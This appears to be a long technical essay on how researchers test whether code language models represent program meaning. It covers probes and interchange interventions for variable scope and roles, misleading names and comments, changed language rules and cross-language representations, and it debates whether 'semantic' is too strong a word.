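The line `global x` makes `x` in `g` refer to the module's `x`, so the program prints 1. If the line is `nonlocal x` instead, `x` in `g` refers to the `x` of the nearest enclosing function that has one, which is `f`, and the program prints 2. The order of the assignments, their indentation and the numbers are the same in both programs, so a rule based only on these features gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about at least one.

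The keyword is now itself a clue to the reference, so the researcher needs other ways to change the reference. The researcher can delete the keyword line and vary the assignment in `f`, so that `g` uses `f`'s `x` when the assignment is `x = 2` and the module's `x` when it is `y = 2`. The researcher can also move `g` into or out of `f`, then train a probe on one kind of edit and test it on the others.

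Names and values need similar treatment. Some test programs should use `total` or `k` in place of `x`, and others should give each variable its own name. A probe trained on programs that use `x` should still label a use of `total` as the module's when it refers to the module's variable. The researcher should draw the numbers at random and sometimes give the module's variable and `f`'s the same value. The output is then the same whichever variable the program reads, which helps distinguish a state that encodes scope from one that encodes the next token.

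Scope graphs can supply the correct labels. As *Language-Parametric Reference Synthesis (Extended)* (2025) explains, the nodes stand for scopes and declarations, and the edges show which scopes are reachable from which. To resolve a name, an algorithm searches the graph under the language's rules. Researchers can change the search rule to get labels for a different language, such as Python 2.0, without changing the programs.

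The baselines can follow those in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, whose test set pairs each variable that has a certain role with a similar variable that lacks it. One baseline is given only the variable's name, and another is given only the code up to the token being read. When the names were unchanged, the name baseline scored 0.500 but the code baseline still scored 0.750, so using `x` everywhere doesn't remove all surface clues. In the scope test, a classifier given the text will be perfect on the keyword pairs, so the useful comparison between it and the probe is on the other edits.

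### Where to read the state

A left-to-right model may reach the `x` in `return x` before the line that determines what `x` refers to. In the keyword programs, `global x` or `nonlocal x` comes earlier, so the reference is already fixed at that point. In both versions of the original program, the reference is not fixed until an unindented line ends `g`.

A probe's failure at `g`'s `x` in either version is therefore not evidence against a representation of scope. The researcher should choose which token to probe for each kind of program before looking at the results, and should also probe the last token before the answer, by which point the model has processed all the relevant code. Programs whose correct assignment is on the first line should be scored separately, because the model that Wu and colleagues trained kept a shortcut for them.

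The model must also be able to do the task. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) reports that language models often get the relations between definitions and uses wrong when predicting a real run. A model might resolve the scope of `x` correctly but then misidentify which function called which. The interchange should therefore use only programs for which the model answers correctly. The researcher could also ask the model directly which line assigns the `x` that `g` returns.

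### A swap that should change 1 into 2

The program with `global x` above is the original, and the model's answer is 1. The source program differs in its numbers and in the order of its assignments:

```python
x = 5

def h():
    x = 7
    return x

def f():
    x = 8
    def g():
        nonlocal x
        return x
    return g()

print(f())
```

This prints 8. The researcher copies the state at the `x` in `g`'s `return x` from the source run into the original run, one layer at a time.

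| What the copied state contains | Answer in the original program |
|---|---|
| A link to `f`'s variable | 2 |
| The value of that variable | 8 |
| A place in the text ("the third assignment" or "the nearest one above") | 3 |
| Nothing that the later layers use | 1 |

As a control, the researcher repeats the swap with `global x` in the source program as well. The reference is then the same in both programs, so swapping in a state that holds only the link should leave the answer at 1.

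An answer of 2 in the main swap would also be consistent with a state that records only the word `nonlocal`, with later layers working out which variable it refers to. A swap in the opposite direction can test this. The original program now contains `nonlocal x`, so its answer is 2. The source program has no keyword, and its `f` assigns `y = 8`, so `g`'s `x` is the module's. If the copied state records only that the keyword is absent, the answer should stay at 2, because `g`'s `x` in the original program would be `f`'s even without the keyword. If it links `x` to the module's variable, the answer should change to 1. This swap has to take place at the last token before the answer, because a later line of the source program's `f` could have assigned `x`.

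### Which results would count against the rival explanations

| Rival explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The state records only the spelling of the name | The probe tells apart two uses of `x` with different declarations, and works on new names |
| The network follows the order or indentation of the assignments | The model is right on both members of the `global` and `nonlocal` pairs, and the main swap gives 2, not 3 |
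| The network uses dynamic scope | The model answers 1 for both versions of the original program, although `f` calls `g` |
| The state records only the keyword | The probe works on programs without keywords, and the opposite swap gives 1 |
| The state is about the next token | The probe is right when both variables hold the same number, and the main swap gives 2, not 8 |
| The probe works out the scope from a record of the text | A new probe does worse on the Python 2.0 labels for the same programs without keywords |
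| The model doesn't use the information | Either swap changes the answer as predicted |

Some results would be inconclusive. If the main swap left the answer at 1, the link might still be at another layer or token. If the swap produced an answer of 2 in only a small share of cases, that would be weak evidence unless the control swaps almost never produced that answer.

One crude rule fits all of these programs: use the `x` of the nearest enclosing block that assigns it, unless a keyword overrides this. That is almost Python's rule, but Python makes an exception for classes, whose variables are not visible inside the functions they contain:

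```python
x = 1

class C:
    x = 2
    def g(self):
        return x

print(C().g())
```

This prints 1. A network that learned only the cruder rule would output 2, even if it passed every other part of the test.

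## Renaming, rewriting and changed meaning

The scope test uses edits that preserve every reference, such as renaming `x`, and edits that change one, such as replacing `global` with `nonlocal`. Both kinds of edit can also test other claims about semantic content. A state that represents a property of a program's meaning should stay the same under edits that preserve that property (invariance) and change under edits that alter it (sensitivity).

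These requirements apply only to the part of the hidden state that a probe reads or later layers use. They can't apply to the whole state, because a new name is a new token and always changes the vector at its position.

Take this program, which prints 6:

```python
total = 0
for n in [3, 1, 2]:
    total = total + n
print(total)
```

Suppose a researcher claims that a state represents `total` as a running sum. Renaming the variable to `best` throughout, or shortening the third line to `total += n`, leaves it a running sum. Changing that line to `total = max(total, n)` makes the variable hold the largest number so far, and the program prints 3.

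| What the state contains | Rename to `best` | `total += n` | `total = max(total, n)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing for every program | stays | stays | stays |
| The variable's name | changes | stays | stays |
| The exact text of the loop | changes | changes | changes |
| Whether the loop contains `max` | stays | stays | changes |
| That the variable is a running sum | stays | stays | changes |

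The constant state in the first row stays the same under every edit, and the copy of the text in the third row changes with every edit, but neither represents a running sum. Across these edits, the state in the fourth row changes exactly when the meaning changes, but it records only whether the word `max` occurs. Replacing the third line with `if n > total: total = n` would show this, because the variable would then hold the largest number even though `max` doesn't occur.

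Whether an edit should leave the state unchanged depends on the property. For example, changing the 3 in the list to a 4 alters the output and the trace, but `total` is still a running sum.

### Eleven roles for variables

Jorma Sajaniemi called the running sum a gatherer, one of eleven variable roles he described in the 2000s for research on how people understand programs. A stepper moves through predictable values, as a loop counter does, a most-recent holder keeps the latest value, and a most-wanted holder keeps the best value so far. The operator alone doesn't determine the role, since a stepper's `i = i + 1` and a gatherer's `total = total + n` both add.

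Vasson and colleagues used these roles to test both demands in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (October 2026). They wrote rules that label a variable by how the code initialises, updates and uses it, and applied them to 126,926 files of real code in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. The rules assigned at least one role to about half of the 3.5 million variables. In a sample of 660 variables, chosen to include rare roles and likely misses, a human annotator agreed with 85.5% of the roles the rules assigned, but the rules found only 67.8% of the roles the annotator identified.

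They then trained linear probes on four layers of each of five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. The test set had 4,238 matched pairs of variables with and without a role. In `total = total + n`, the name on the left comes before the expression that determines its role, so they inserted another mention of the variable after the statement, such as `print(total)`, and probed there.

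They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen variable with the role higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages for the five models were between 0.906 and 0.913.

To test invariance, the researchers gave neutral names to both variables in 100 pairs per role. The probes' AUROC on these pairs fell by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. The AUROC of a classifier given only the names fell from 0.602 to 0.492, which is about chance. The probes therefore depended little on the variable's own name, but they could still have used the comments and the names of other variables, which were left unchanged.

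The sensitivity test used 1,698 pairs of programs, each consisting of an original and a copy edited so that the variable no longer has its role, for example by changing `total += result` to `total = result`. Language models, not people, checked that the edits had this effect. The probes scored the original higher than the copy in 81.3% to 87.7% of pairs. The text-only classifier, which just counts short strings of characters, did so in 75.0%, so this simple method can achieve much of the probes' success.

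Accuracy depended heavily on the probe's position. At one of the four layers, probes on the variable's original occurrence ranked these pairs correctly only 49.5% to 59.4% of the time. Probes at the end of the unmodified statement were correct 79.0% to 91.5% of the time, so high accuracy doesn't require the inserted mention.

### Correct rankings and wrong decisions

The probes usually ranked the two programs correctly, but they still classified 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the role that the edit had removed. This can happen when a probe scores the edited copy lower than the original but still above the threshold for the role. For example, if the threshold for "gatherer" is 0.5 and a probe gives the original program 0.9 and the edited copy 0.7, it ranks the two correctly but misclassifies the copy.

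The researchers chose the thresholds on matched pairs, in which the variable without the role usually comes from a different program. An edited copy keeps nearly everything around the changed line, including the initial zero, the loop and the later use of the result. These surroundings are typical of a gatherer and probably keep the score high. A higher threshold would reject more of the copies but also real gatherers in less typical surroundings.

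So the probes respond both to what happens to the variable and to how much the surrounding code looks like code in which that role occurs. This may be partly due to their training on matched pairs, which allows them to use the surrounding code. A probe trained on edited copies might find a cleaner signal in the same states. The evidence so far is good for invariance under neutral renaming but mixed for sensitivity to changes in meaning.

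### Steering a model towards a role

The researchers also intervened while three Gemma models wrote short Python programs. They used a sparse autoencoder to find directions associated with roles. This second network expresses each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They then added a direction to the hidden states or removed it from the model, and checked whether the finished program contained the role and passed its tests.

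| Model | Cases in which removal made the role disappear | Cases in which the program also passed its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 of 91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 of 109 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 of 187 |

A role also disappears when the model writes nonsense, so the second column matters more. The passes are few partly because the models solved only 33, 14 and 67 of the 121 tasks without any intervention. A comparison with random directions from the same autoencoder accounts for this low baseline. The role directions produced a changed role and a passing program more often than the random ones, by 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points for removal and 0.9 to 1.9 for addition, but all six confidence intervals include zero.

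In a smaller experiment, the researchers used practice tasks to choose a steering strength that lowered correctness by no more than five percentage points. The best strength was zero in ten of the eleven combinations of model and role.

These results don't pass Harding's test for use, but they also don't show that the models ignore roles. A correct program may solve the task without the expected role, and a state that helps a model read code doesn't necessarily control what it writes.

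### When names and comments contradict the code

Older work found that models relied heavily on names. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* cites 2022 work in which Yang and colleagues made code models fail by giving variables plausible new names. In 2024, Wang and colleagues found that random and misleading names both harmed code search, and that misleading ones were often worse. Names can still matter even though neutral renaming causes only small losses, because neutral names remove clues without adding the false ones that misleading names do.

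Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, studied false clues with 45 triplets of short Python programs. In one triplet, the wording says "even" and the code checks for a remainder of 0. The second version changes "even" to "odd" and leaves the executable code alone, which tests invariance. The third keeps the wording and changes the 0 to 1, which tests sensitivity. These are the percentages of outputs that four models from 2023 and 2024 predicted correctly:

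| Model | Wording and code agree | Wording changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9 | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8 | 35.6 | 33.3 |

The average drop was 39.7 points, and up to 49% of a model's answers matched the misleading wording. When the models wrote unit tests for the same programs, the share of correct assertions fell by 18.5 to 43.9 points. The researchers kept a pair only if at least one of the four models answered correctly when wording and code agreed and followed the wording when they conflicted, so these figures don't measure how often such conflicts mislead models in general.

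Abdelsalam and colleagues then swapped hidden states between the agreeing and the conflicting version, one position and layer at a time. They scored each swap by how far it moved the model's preference between the two candidate answers. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means the preference matched the other version's.

Swaps at the changed word worked best around layer 2, with a median score of 1.01, and swaps at the last token worked best around layers 23 to 26, with a median of 1.00. Both results are unsurprising, because swapping the state of the only changed word in an early layer is nearly the same as changing the word, and the last token's state in a late layer nearly determines the answer.

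The swaps at other tokens are more informative. In a typical run, only one token in between had a substantial effect, which was strongest around layers 10 and 11 and had a median score of 0.52. This median includes only effects of at least 0.3, which raises it. In the example above, one such token was the `0` in the code. It is the same in both versions of the program, but its state differed depending on whether the wording used "even" or "odd", and the later layers used this difference.

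This is a failure of invariance in a state that the model uses, which wrong answers alone could not establish. The state at `0` might represent the wrong test for parity, or it might only carry the word "odd" forward until a later layer combines it with the code.

### Telling a model that the rules have changed

The meaning of a program also changes if the rules of the language do. In Jin and Rinard's alternative semantics, only the probe had to handle the new meanings. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rules to the models. Each prompt contains a program in a small C-like language and a formal semantics for it. In one condition, the rules swap the meanings of familiar operators, so that `2+2` is 0. In another, characters from the ancient Caucasian-Albanian script replace operators and keywords, and only the supplied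 rules define them.

The PLSemanticsBench benchmark includes programs written by people, programs translated by a language model and much longer programs from an automatic generator. The best of eleven models correctly predicted up to 90% of final program states under the ordinary rules. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points under changed rules and on more complex programs. When models had to write out the whole execution, the best scored 35% and most scored zero.

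A model can make many mistakes when tracing a long execution, so a low score may have little to do with meaning. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) therefore set a much less demanding task in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*. They took 491 valid programs and made five faulty copies of each, with one kind of error per copy, such as a division by zero or an undeclared variable. The model has to say whether a program is valid and, if it isn't, which rule it breaks. Random answers are right about 17% of the time.

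When the rules exchange two symbols, the programs exchange them as well. The faulty line `a = (3045 / 0)` then becomes `a = (3045 * 0)`, which looks harmless but is still a division by zero under the supplied rules. These are some of the accuracies on programs written by people, with the rules in one of the two formats that the researchers tried:

| Model | Ordinary rules (%) | Exchanged symbols (%) | New symbols (%) |
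|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 |
| Ministral 3 14B, reasoning in writing | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| Ministral 3 14B, answering directly | 90 | 75 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, reasoning in writing | 99 | 81 | 72 |

Marinov and colleagues conclude that the models rely on what they learned in training and don't apply the supplied rules systematically. The best evidence for this is DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, which handled new symbols almost perfectly. It could evidently follow the rules, so its loss of 22 points on exchanged symbols most likely comes from their familiar meanings. But across all models and both formats, the median loss was larger for new symbols (32 points) than for exchanged ones (19), so many of the models seem to have difficulty mainly with applying unfamiliar rules at all. Program length matters too. On generated programs, with a median of 786 lines, DeepSeek-Qwen scored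 89%, 58% and 68% in the three conditions.

Detecting the undeclared variables is weak evidence that a model represents scope. In the published example, the name `y` occurs nowhere else in the program, so a model can detect the error without working out which declaration a name refers to.

These scores also don't show what the models' internal states represent. Ministral 3 14B is the same network in both rows of the table, but with new symbols it scored 32% when the prompt didn't ask for written reasoning and 91% when it did. With written reasoning, the model can read intermediate results back from its own text and needn't hold them all in its hidden states. Without it, the right rule might have been present at some layer but not reached the output. Testing this would require probing the hidden states under both sets of rules and swapping them between runs.

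### The same computation in another language

Translating a program into another language changes almost all of its text but not what it computes, so translation is a demanding test of invariance. The attention heads that North and colleagues found in three languages may only have copied the word for a type. Later studies looked for something more abstract.

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens, which applies a model's final operation to an intermediate hidden state to see which tokens it would predict. In the intermediate layers, English words and programming-language keywords were at first more probable than the token that the model should produce, but their probability fell as that token's rose. This suggests that languages share some intermediate vocabulary, but a state that gives a familiar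 keyword high probability needn't represent what the program does. Kargaran and colleagues also found language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 for most of the languages, but not for Java or C#, which overlap heavily with other languages.

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, questioned the method behind such neuron counts. When they switched off the neurons it picked out as "Python" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's score for writing Python fell by 7.7%, while its score for JavaScript fell by 36.4%. Their own method also accounts for how much each neuron affects the model's predictions, and switching off the neurons it selected mostly harmed performance in the intended language.

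Yin and colleagues also report that states in the middle layers, which they call "concept layers", change least when the wording and syntax of code change, and that fine details of syntax are hardest to recover there. AST-Probe found the middle layers best for recovering syntax trees, but it used older models and a different probe. Yin and colleagues' two findings mainly show what the states leave out, and don't establish that the states would respond to an edit as small as changing `+` to `-`.

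An intervention by Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, addresses sensitivity and use together. Each prompt describes a function and names a language, then ends with a passage that is the same in every prompt. Once the model has read the prompt, the researchers block its access to the description, so it has to write the program from what it stored at the final passage. Suppose the model is about to write a Java function that sums digits. The researchers change what it has stored by adding

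$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}_{\lambda}\left[\bar Z(f^{*},\lambda)-\bar Z(f,\lambda)\right],$$

where $\bar Z(f,\lambda)$ is the average stored state for function $f$ in language $\lambda$. Here $f$ sums digits, $f^{*}$ multiplies them, and the mean covers languages other than Java. If the model stores the function separately from the language, it should now write a Java program that multiplies digits.

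In Gemma-4-31B, two other recent transformers and a recurrent network, edits derived from other programming languages achieved most of the effect of edits derived from the same language. An edit counted as successful only if the resulting program ran and passed six tests. Combining one edit for the function with another for the language also worked, starting from a prompt that specified neither. Adding a third edit, for recursion or iteration, worked much less well. The same edits failed in Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code.

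A toy experiment in the same paper shows why such states can't be inferred from performance. Christensen and colleagues trained two small transformers on artificial data in which several "languages" shared the same functions. Both predicted the data equally well. Combined edits for function and language succeeded in 99% of trials in the model that could attend only to the last eight tokens, but in 9% in the model with unrestricted attention, because it had stored little at the edited position.

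The results on the large models come from four tasks that the models could already solve, with 36 trials for most of the tests. The prompts also described each function in the same words, whatever the programming language. The edit may therefore carry the meaning of a phrase like "the product of the digits", which the model could have learned from ordinary prose. To show that models represent what code does, one could replace the description with a program. The edit would come from programs in other languages, and the model would predict what a Java program returns for 234. If the edit changed the answer from 9, the sum of the digits, to 24, their product, the state would carry a function that the model had worked out from the code.

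## Whether "semantic" is too strong a word

Suppose someone repeated Christensen and colleagues' experiment with programs instead of the descriptions, and the edit changed the answer from 9 to 24. A cautious researcher would report that adding a certain vector changes the output in a certain way. A bolder one would say the model represents what the function does, and a press release might say it understands code. Critics of the word "semantic" think it makes moving from the cautious claim to the stronger ones too easy. They complain that experimenters choose the label themselves, that simpler mechanisms explain the results, that models only exploit regularities of text, and that readers take "semantic" to mean that the model understands.

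### Who chooses the label

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers against calling part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then treating the name as a finding. He called such names wishful mnemonics. His remedy, quoted by Mitchell (2021) in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, was to call the program's main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes it implements some part of understanding.

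Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Research on code has similar cases. In Zhang and colleagues' published example of "Variable Scope Detection", the labels record which branch a variable occurs in. North and colleagues said they would study function scope but tested only types. Jin and Rinard's semantic-content score can look fairly good even when the probe gets the robot's direction wrong most of the time.

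The philosopher Frances Egan has a more general reason for distrusting labels. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she denies that any special relation connects a mental state to what it is about. In her view, scientists attribute content to a state as a "gloss", an informal description that serves their purposes, and the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. For example, a scientist may take a frog's response to moving dark spots to mean a fly when explaining the frog's place in its environment, food when explaining its survival, or a small dark moving thing when explaining how its prey-catching mechanism works.

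Applied to probes for scope, the objection runs like this.

1. The experimenter picks the property and labels the programs before training the probe.
2. Other properties correlate with the same hidden state.
3. Nothing about the state makes one of these properties its content, so the experimenter picks whichever suits the explanation.
4. "This state represents scope" therefore reflects the experimenter's purposes and describes no further fact about the state.

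The first premise is true, but choosing the question doesn't determine the answer. A researcher can label uses of `x` "global" and "local" and then find that no probe predicts the labels. McDermott also allowed researchers to justify a name, since he presumed them guilty only "until proven innocent". Suppose we call the direction that a scope probe finds "direction 34", and swap only that part of the state between the `global` and `nonlocal` programs of the scope test. If that part carries a link to `f`'s variable, we would expect an answer of 2. That answer would support the name "scope", and the experimenter's choice of name could not have caused it.

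Orlandi (2026) rejects the third premise in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's book. We can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, but that doesn't imply that they represent nothing, or that our interests determine what they represent. Some attributions of content are better than others, because the mechanism, the system it belongs to and the environment constrain what is plausible. A state could have had different content in another system, but its content in this one is no less real for that.

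Egan's view also poses less of a threat to claims that states represent scope than to claims that they represent flies. She accepts that an adding system has states that stand for the addends and sums, provided this description captures how the system's states cause one another. She calls these mathematical contents, and Orlandi reports that she treats them as essential to describing what the system computes. Scope resolution is also a function, which maps uses of names to declarations. If interchange interventions show that a network's states interact as this function requires, Egan's account allows us to describe them in terms of names and declarations.

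Egan would add that there is little point in asking whether the states *really* represent declarations. Orlandi answers that the mapping's success at predicting behaviour needs an explanation, and that realists can explain it by saying the states have that content. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies call Egan's realism about internal states and pragmatism about their content "uneasy bedfellows". But realists and deflationists would run the same experiments on scope, and both should reject a description that rests only on the experimenter's choice of training labels.

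### Concept semantics or copied pairs

A recent dispute over the word "semantics" concerns in-context graph tracing, a task in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park et al., 2025). In one version, 16 unrelated words such as `apple`, `bird` and `sand` occupy the squares of a 4-by-4 grid. The researchers take a random walk on the grid, moving one square up, down or sideways at each step. They give the model the list of words they pass, but not the grid itself. The model has to continue the list with a word from a square next to the last word's square.

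After about 1,000 words, Llama-3.1-8B puts about 90% of its probability on valid next words. Its hidden states also change. Averaging the late-layer states for each word and projecting the 16 averages onto the two directions in which they vary most reveals the grid, with neighbouring words close together. Park and colleagues found that this arrangement was complete shortly before accuracy rose quickly. They concluded that the model can do the task because its states have reorganised, and that models can rearrange their states to reflect "concept semantics specified entirely in-context".

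Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reproduced the main results and proposed induction circuits as a simpler explanation. An induction circuit consists of two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the position after it. Induction heads then find the positions just after earlier occurrences of the current word. Together they apply the rule "if B followed A before, predict B after A".

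1. In a random walk, any word that has followed `apple` is a neighbour of `apple`, so the copying rule always gives a valid answer.
2. Previous-token heads add some of the preceding word's state to the current one, and the preceding word is also always a neighbour.
3. Averaged over many occurrences, the state for each word therefore contains a mixture of its neighbours, which is enough to produce the grid.
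4. So neither the correct answers nor the grid shows that the model has learned what the words mean in this context.

Arditi tested the first part by switching off heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.60 without the top 4 induction heads, to 0.40 without the top 32, and to 0.30 without the top 32 previous-token heads. Switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85. The grid remained when the induction heads were switched off, but not when the previous-token heads were.

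For the second part, Arditi gave each word a random vector $e_i$ of 4,096 numbers and added the average of its neighbours' vectors once, where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} e_j.$$

The grid was clearly visible in the mixed vectors but not at all in the random ones. Random vectors of this size are nearly perpendicular, so their overlaps (dot products) after mixing are easy to calculate. If the random vectors are scaled to length 1, two adjacent words in the middle of the grid have an overlap of about 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 after mixing, since each vector now contains a quarter of the other. Two words in the middle that touch only diagonally share two neighbours, which gives an overlap of about 1/8. For words in opposite corners, the overlap is about 0. The overlaps therefore reflect distance on the grid, even though no step computes a position.

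The best reply is that a by-product can still contribute to the model's predictions. In an unreviewed blog post, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome removed three directions from the model's states that together contain most of the grid. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the three directions as well reduced it to 20%, barely above the 18.8% expected from guessing. Ransome infers that the grid is a significant part of how these heads contribute.

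Ransome's result shows that the model uses those directions, but not that it uses them as a grid. The directions also help to tell the 16 words apart, which an induction circuit must do to match the current word with its earlier occurrences. Grid neighbours that have not yet appeared side by side would provide a better test. If the walk has never gone between `apple` and `bird`, the copying rule gives `bird` no support after `apple`, but a model that had inferred the grid from the other links could still predict it.

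*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori et al., 2026) tests whether models can use the representations beyond the immediate next step. In one condition, the model had to continue the walk only after several intervening tokens. Arditi summarises the result by calling the representations largely "inert", because the models encode the layout but have difficulty using it in later spatial reasoning. Arditi also admits gaps in the induction explanation. Previous-token heads work from the first words, but the grid becomes clear only late in the sequence, and real heads transform what they copy instead of just adding it.

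On present evidence, the term "concept semantics" is too strong for this task, but a simple mechanism doesn't always rule out a semantic description. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists describe mechanisms at several levels, from ecosystems to molecules, without treating the lowest as the only real one. The attention heads that Wu, Geiger and Millière found in their chain-following model also just copy information between positions. But they copy it along the chain of assignments, so a description in terms of variables and values correctly predicts the effect of a swap.

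A low-level mechanism is an alternative to a semantic one only if the two would behave differently in some case. In the first version of the `f`, `g` and `h` program, an induction circuit can predict the `x` in `g`'s `return x` because `x` followed `return` in `h`. The circuit predicts the right token without linking the name to any declaration, so asking the model what the program prints would expose the difference.

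### Regularities of text

Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) raise a broader doubt in *Thinking Machines*, a review of mathematical reasoning in language models. They define the state of a computation as all the information that characterises it at a given instant, including the contents of memory for a running program. They accept that models writing code track something like this surprisingly well, but deny that the ability rests on "a genuine internal simulation of execution".

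1. Code is highly regular. Programmers declare, update and use variables in predictable ways, and loops and functions follow familiar templates.
2. Training on the next token teaches a model these regularities as correlations between tokens.
3. The correlations are enough for the model to continue code as if it were tracking the program's state.
4. When code departs from the familiar templates, this apparent tracking breaks down.
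5. So the model reconstructs the state from patterns of text and does not maintain it.

The passage on coding cites no probing or intervention experiments, and the conclusion doesn't follow from the first three premises, which describe what the model learned from and how well it performs, but not what it computes. A network could learn from regularities of text to update a stored value at each assignment, because that is the most reliable way to predict the next token. Asperti and colleagues later concede that models do have an internal state, though a "distributed, soft, and probabilistic" one. A soft state can still be about a program, since a model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to `x` being 5 has information about the value of `x`.

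The results on misleading wording and exchanged symbols give some support to their fourth premise. But Wu, Geiger and Millière's model could follow chains much longer than any in its training data. That model was trained only on artificial programs, so its success doesn't show what a model trained on ordinary code does.

An intervention could separate the two explanations more directly. Take this program, which prints 3:

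```python
total = 5
total = total - 2
count = total
total = 9
print(count)
```

The right answer, 3, does not appear in the text, so copying a number from the text can't produce it. The source program begins with the lines `total = 8` and `total = total - 4`, and it outputs 4. The researcher copies the state at the last token of the second line from the source run into the original run, one layer at a time.

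| What the copied state contributes | Answer in the original program |
|---|---|
| The new value of `total` | 4 |
| Only the number to subtract | 1 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 3 |

In the earliest layers the answer should be 1 either way, because the hidden state there is little more than the token `4`. If the answer then becomes 4 in deeper layers, the model has stored the updated value at that line and uses it later. Someone could still say that the model learned "5 minus 2 is 3" as a regularity of text, but that is a claim about how the model performs the update, and it assumes there is a state to update. If the answer goes from 1 straight to 3, the model doesn't use an updated value at that position. The same result at the following lines would favour Asperti and colleagues' description.

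Their argument is stronger when they distinguish state held in a model's hidden activations from state held in an outside tool, such as a Python interpreter, or in the model's own written reasoning. A coding system that runs its tests after every change can succeed because the interpreter holds the program state, in which case its success is not evidence for or against semantic content in the hidden activations.

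### From "semantic" to "understands"

Jin and Rinard's experiments examined three features of a simulated robot's state. MIT News reported them under a headline about language models that "develop their own understanding of reality". Critics can object that this headline claims more than the experiments tested.

1. In the theory of programming languages, a semantic property is one that a mathematical definition of the language determines, such as which declaration a name refers to.
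2. In ordinary speech, someone who grasps the semantics of a program understands it.
3. Understanding a program involves much more than having an internal state that goes with one such property. A person who understands it can explain it, repair it and say what would happen if a line changed.
4. Readers who learn that a model "represents program semantics" will expect these abilities too.
5. So researchers should use another word.

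One defence of such words is that everyone in the field knows they are shorthand. Mitchell considers this defence for words like "read", "goal" and "thought", and answers that the shorthand misleads the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their systems. That answer seems right for "understands", and Searle's Chinese room argument is also about whether machines understand. Mitchell's answer is less clearly right for "semantic", which has an exact technical meaning that writers can state in a clause.

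The debate over whether models have beliefs shows that criticism of a word can improve experiments. Azaria and Mitchell titled their 2023 paper on truth probes "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". As Williams and colleagues explain, lying on the usual definition requires asserting something one believes to be false, and it is controversial whether language models believe or assert anything. After Levinstein and Herrmann criticised such claims, Marks and Tegmark built new datasets to address the probes' poor generalisation and used interventions to test whether the internal states affect the output appropriately.

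Williams and colleagues also distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content, which makes the shorthand less misleading. The vehicle is the internal item that carries the content, such as a direction in the hidden states, and the content is the condition it represents. Researchers use "feature" for both. A "scope feature" could be a direction at layer 14 or the fact that `x` is global, so it is easy to mistake finding the direction for showing that it represents that fact. A writer who names the vehicle and the content separately has to say what evidence connects them.

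Dropping representational language altogether would also have a drawback, because a researcher could then report only that a swap raises the probability of "2" in one program, "6" in another and "40" in a third. The claim that the state links `x` to `f`'s variable covers all three cases and predicts the result for a program that nobody has tried. It also predicts which wrong answer the model will give when the link is wrong. Similarly, Egan, who regards content as a gloss, supports using it because it lets scientists sort a system's runs into accurate ones and mistakes. When a representational claim makes no such predictions, "correlates with" is the better wording.

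### Wording to match the evidence

Claims about semantic content can come in grades, much as Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief do. The table gives four versions of an invented sentence from an abstract, "Our model understands variable scope," one for each grade of evidence.

| Grade | Evidence required | What the abstract could say |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe predicts the property on unseen programs | "A linear probe at layer 14 predicts whether a name refers to a global or a local variable." |
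| Decodable beyond surface controls | The probe beats classifiers given names, layout and keywords, and works on new kinds of program | "The probe still works when all variables share one name, and does better than indentation, assignment order and keywords allow." |
| Causally used | Changing the state changes the output as the proposed content predicts | "Replacing the state that links `x` to one variable with a state that links it to another makes the model give the second variable's value." |
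| Used, with errors that explain failures | On wrong answers the state has the wrong label, and correcting the label corrects the answer | "When the model reads the wrong variable, this state often links `x` to that variable, and correcting the link usually corrects the answer." |

Each sentence should also identify the model, the token position and the kind of program, and back up words like "usually" and "often" with numbers. The second grade leaves open whether the network or the probe computed the scope, so it needs a control such as an alternative semantics. Evidence for the third grade is weak if the researcher used an unrestricted nonlinear map to choose what to swap.

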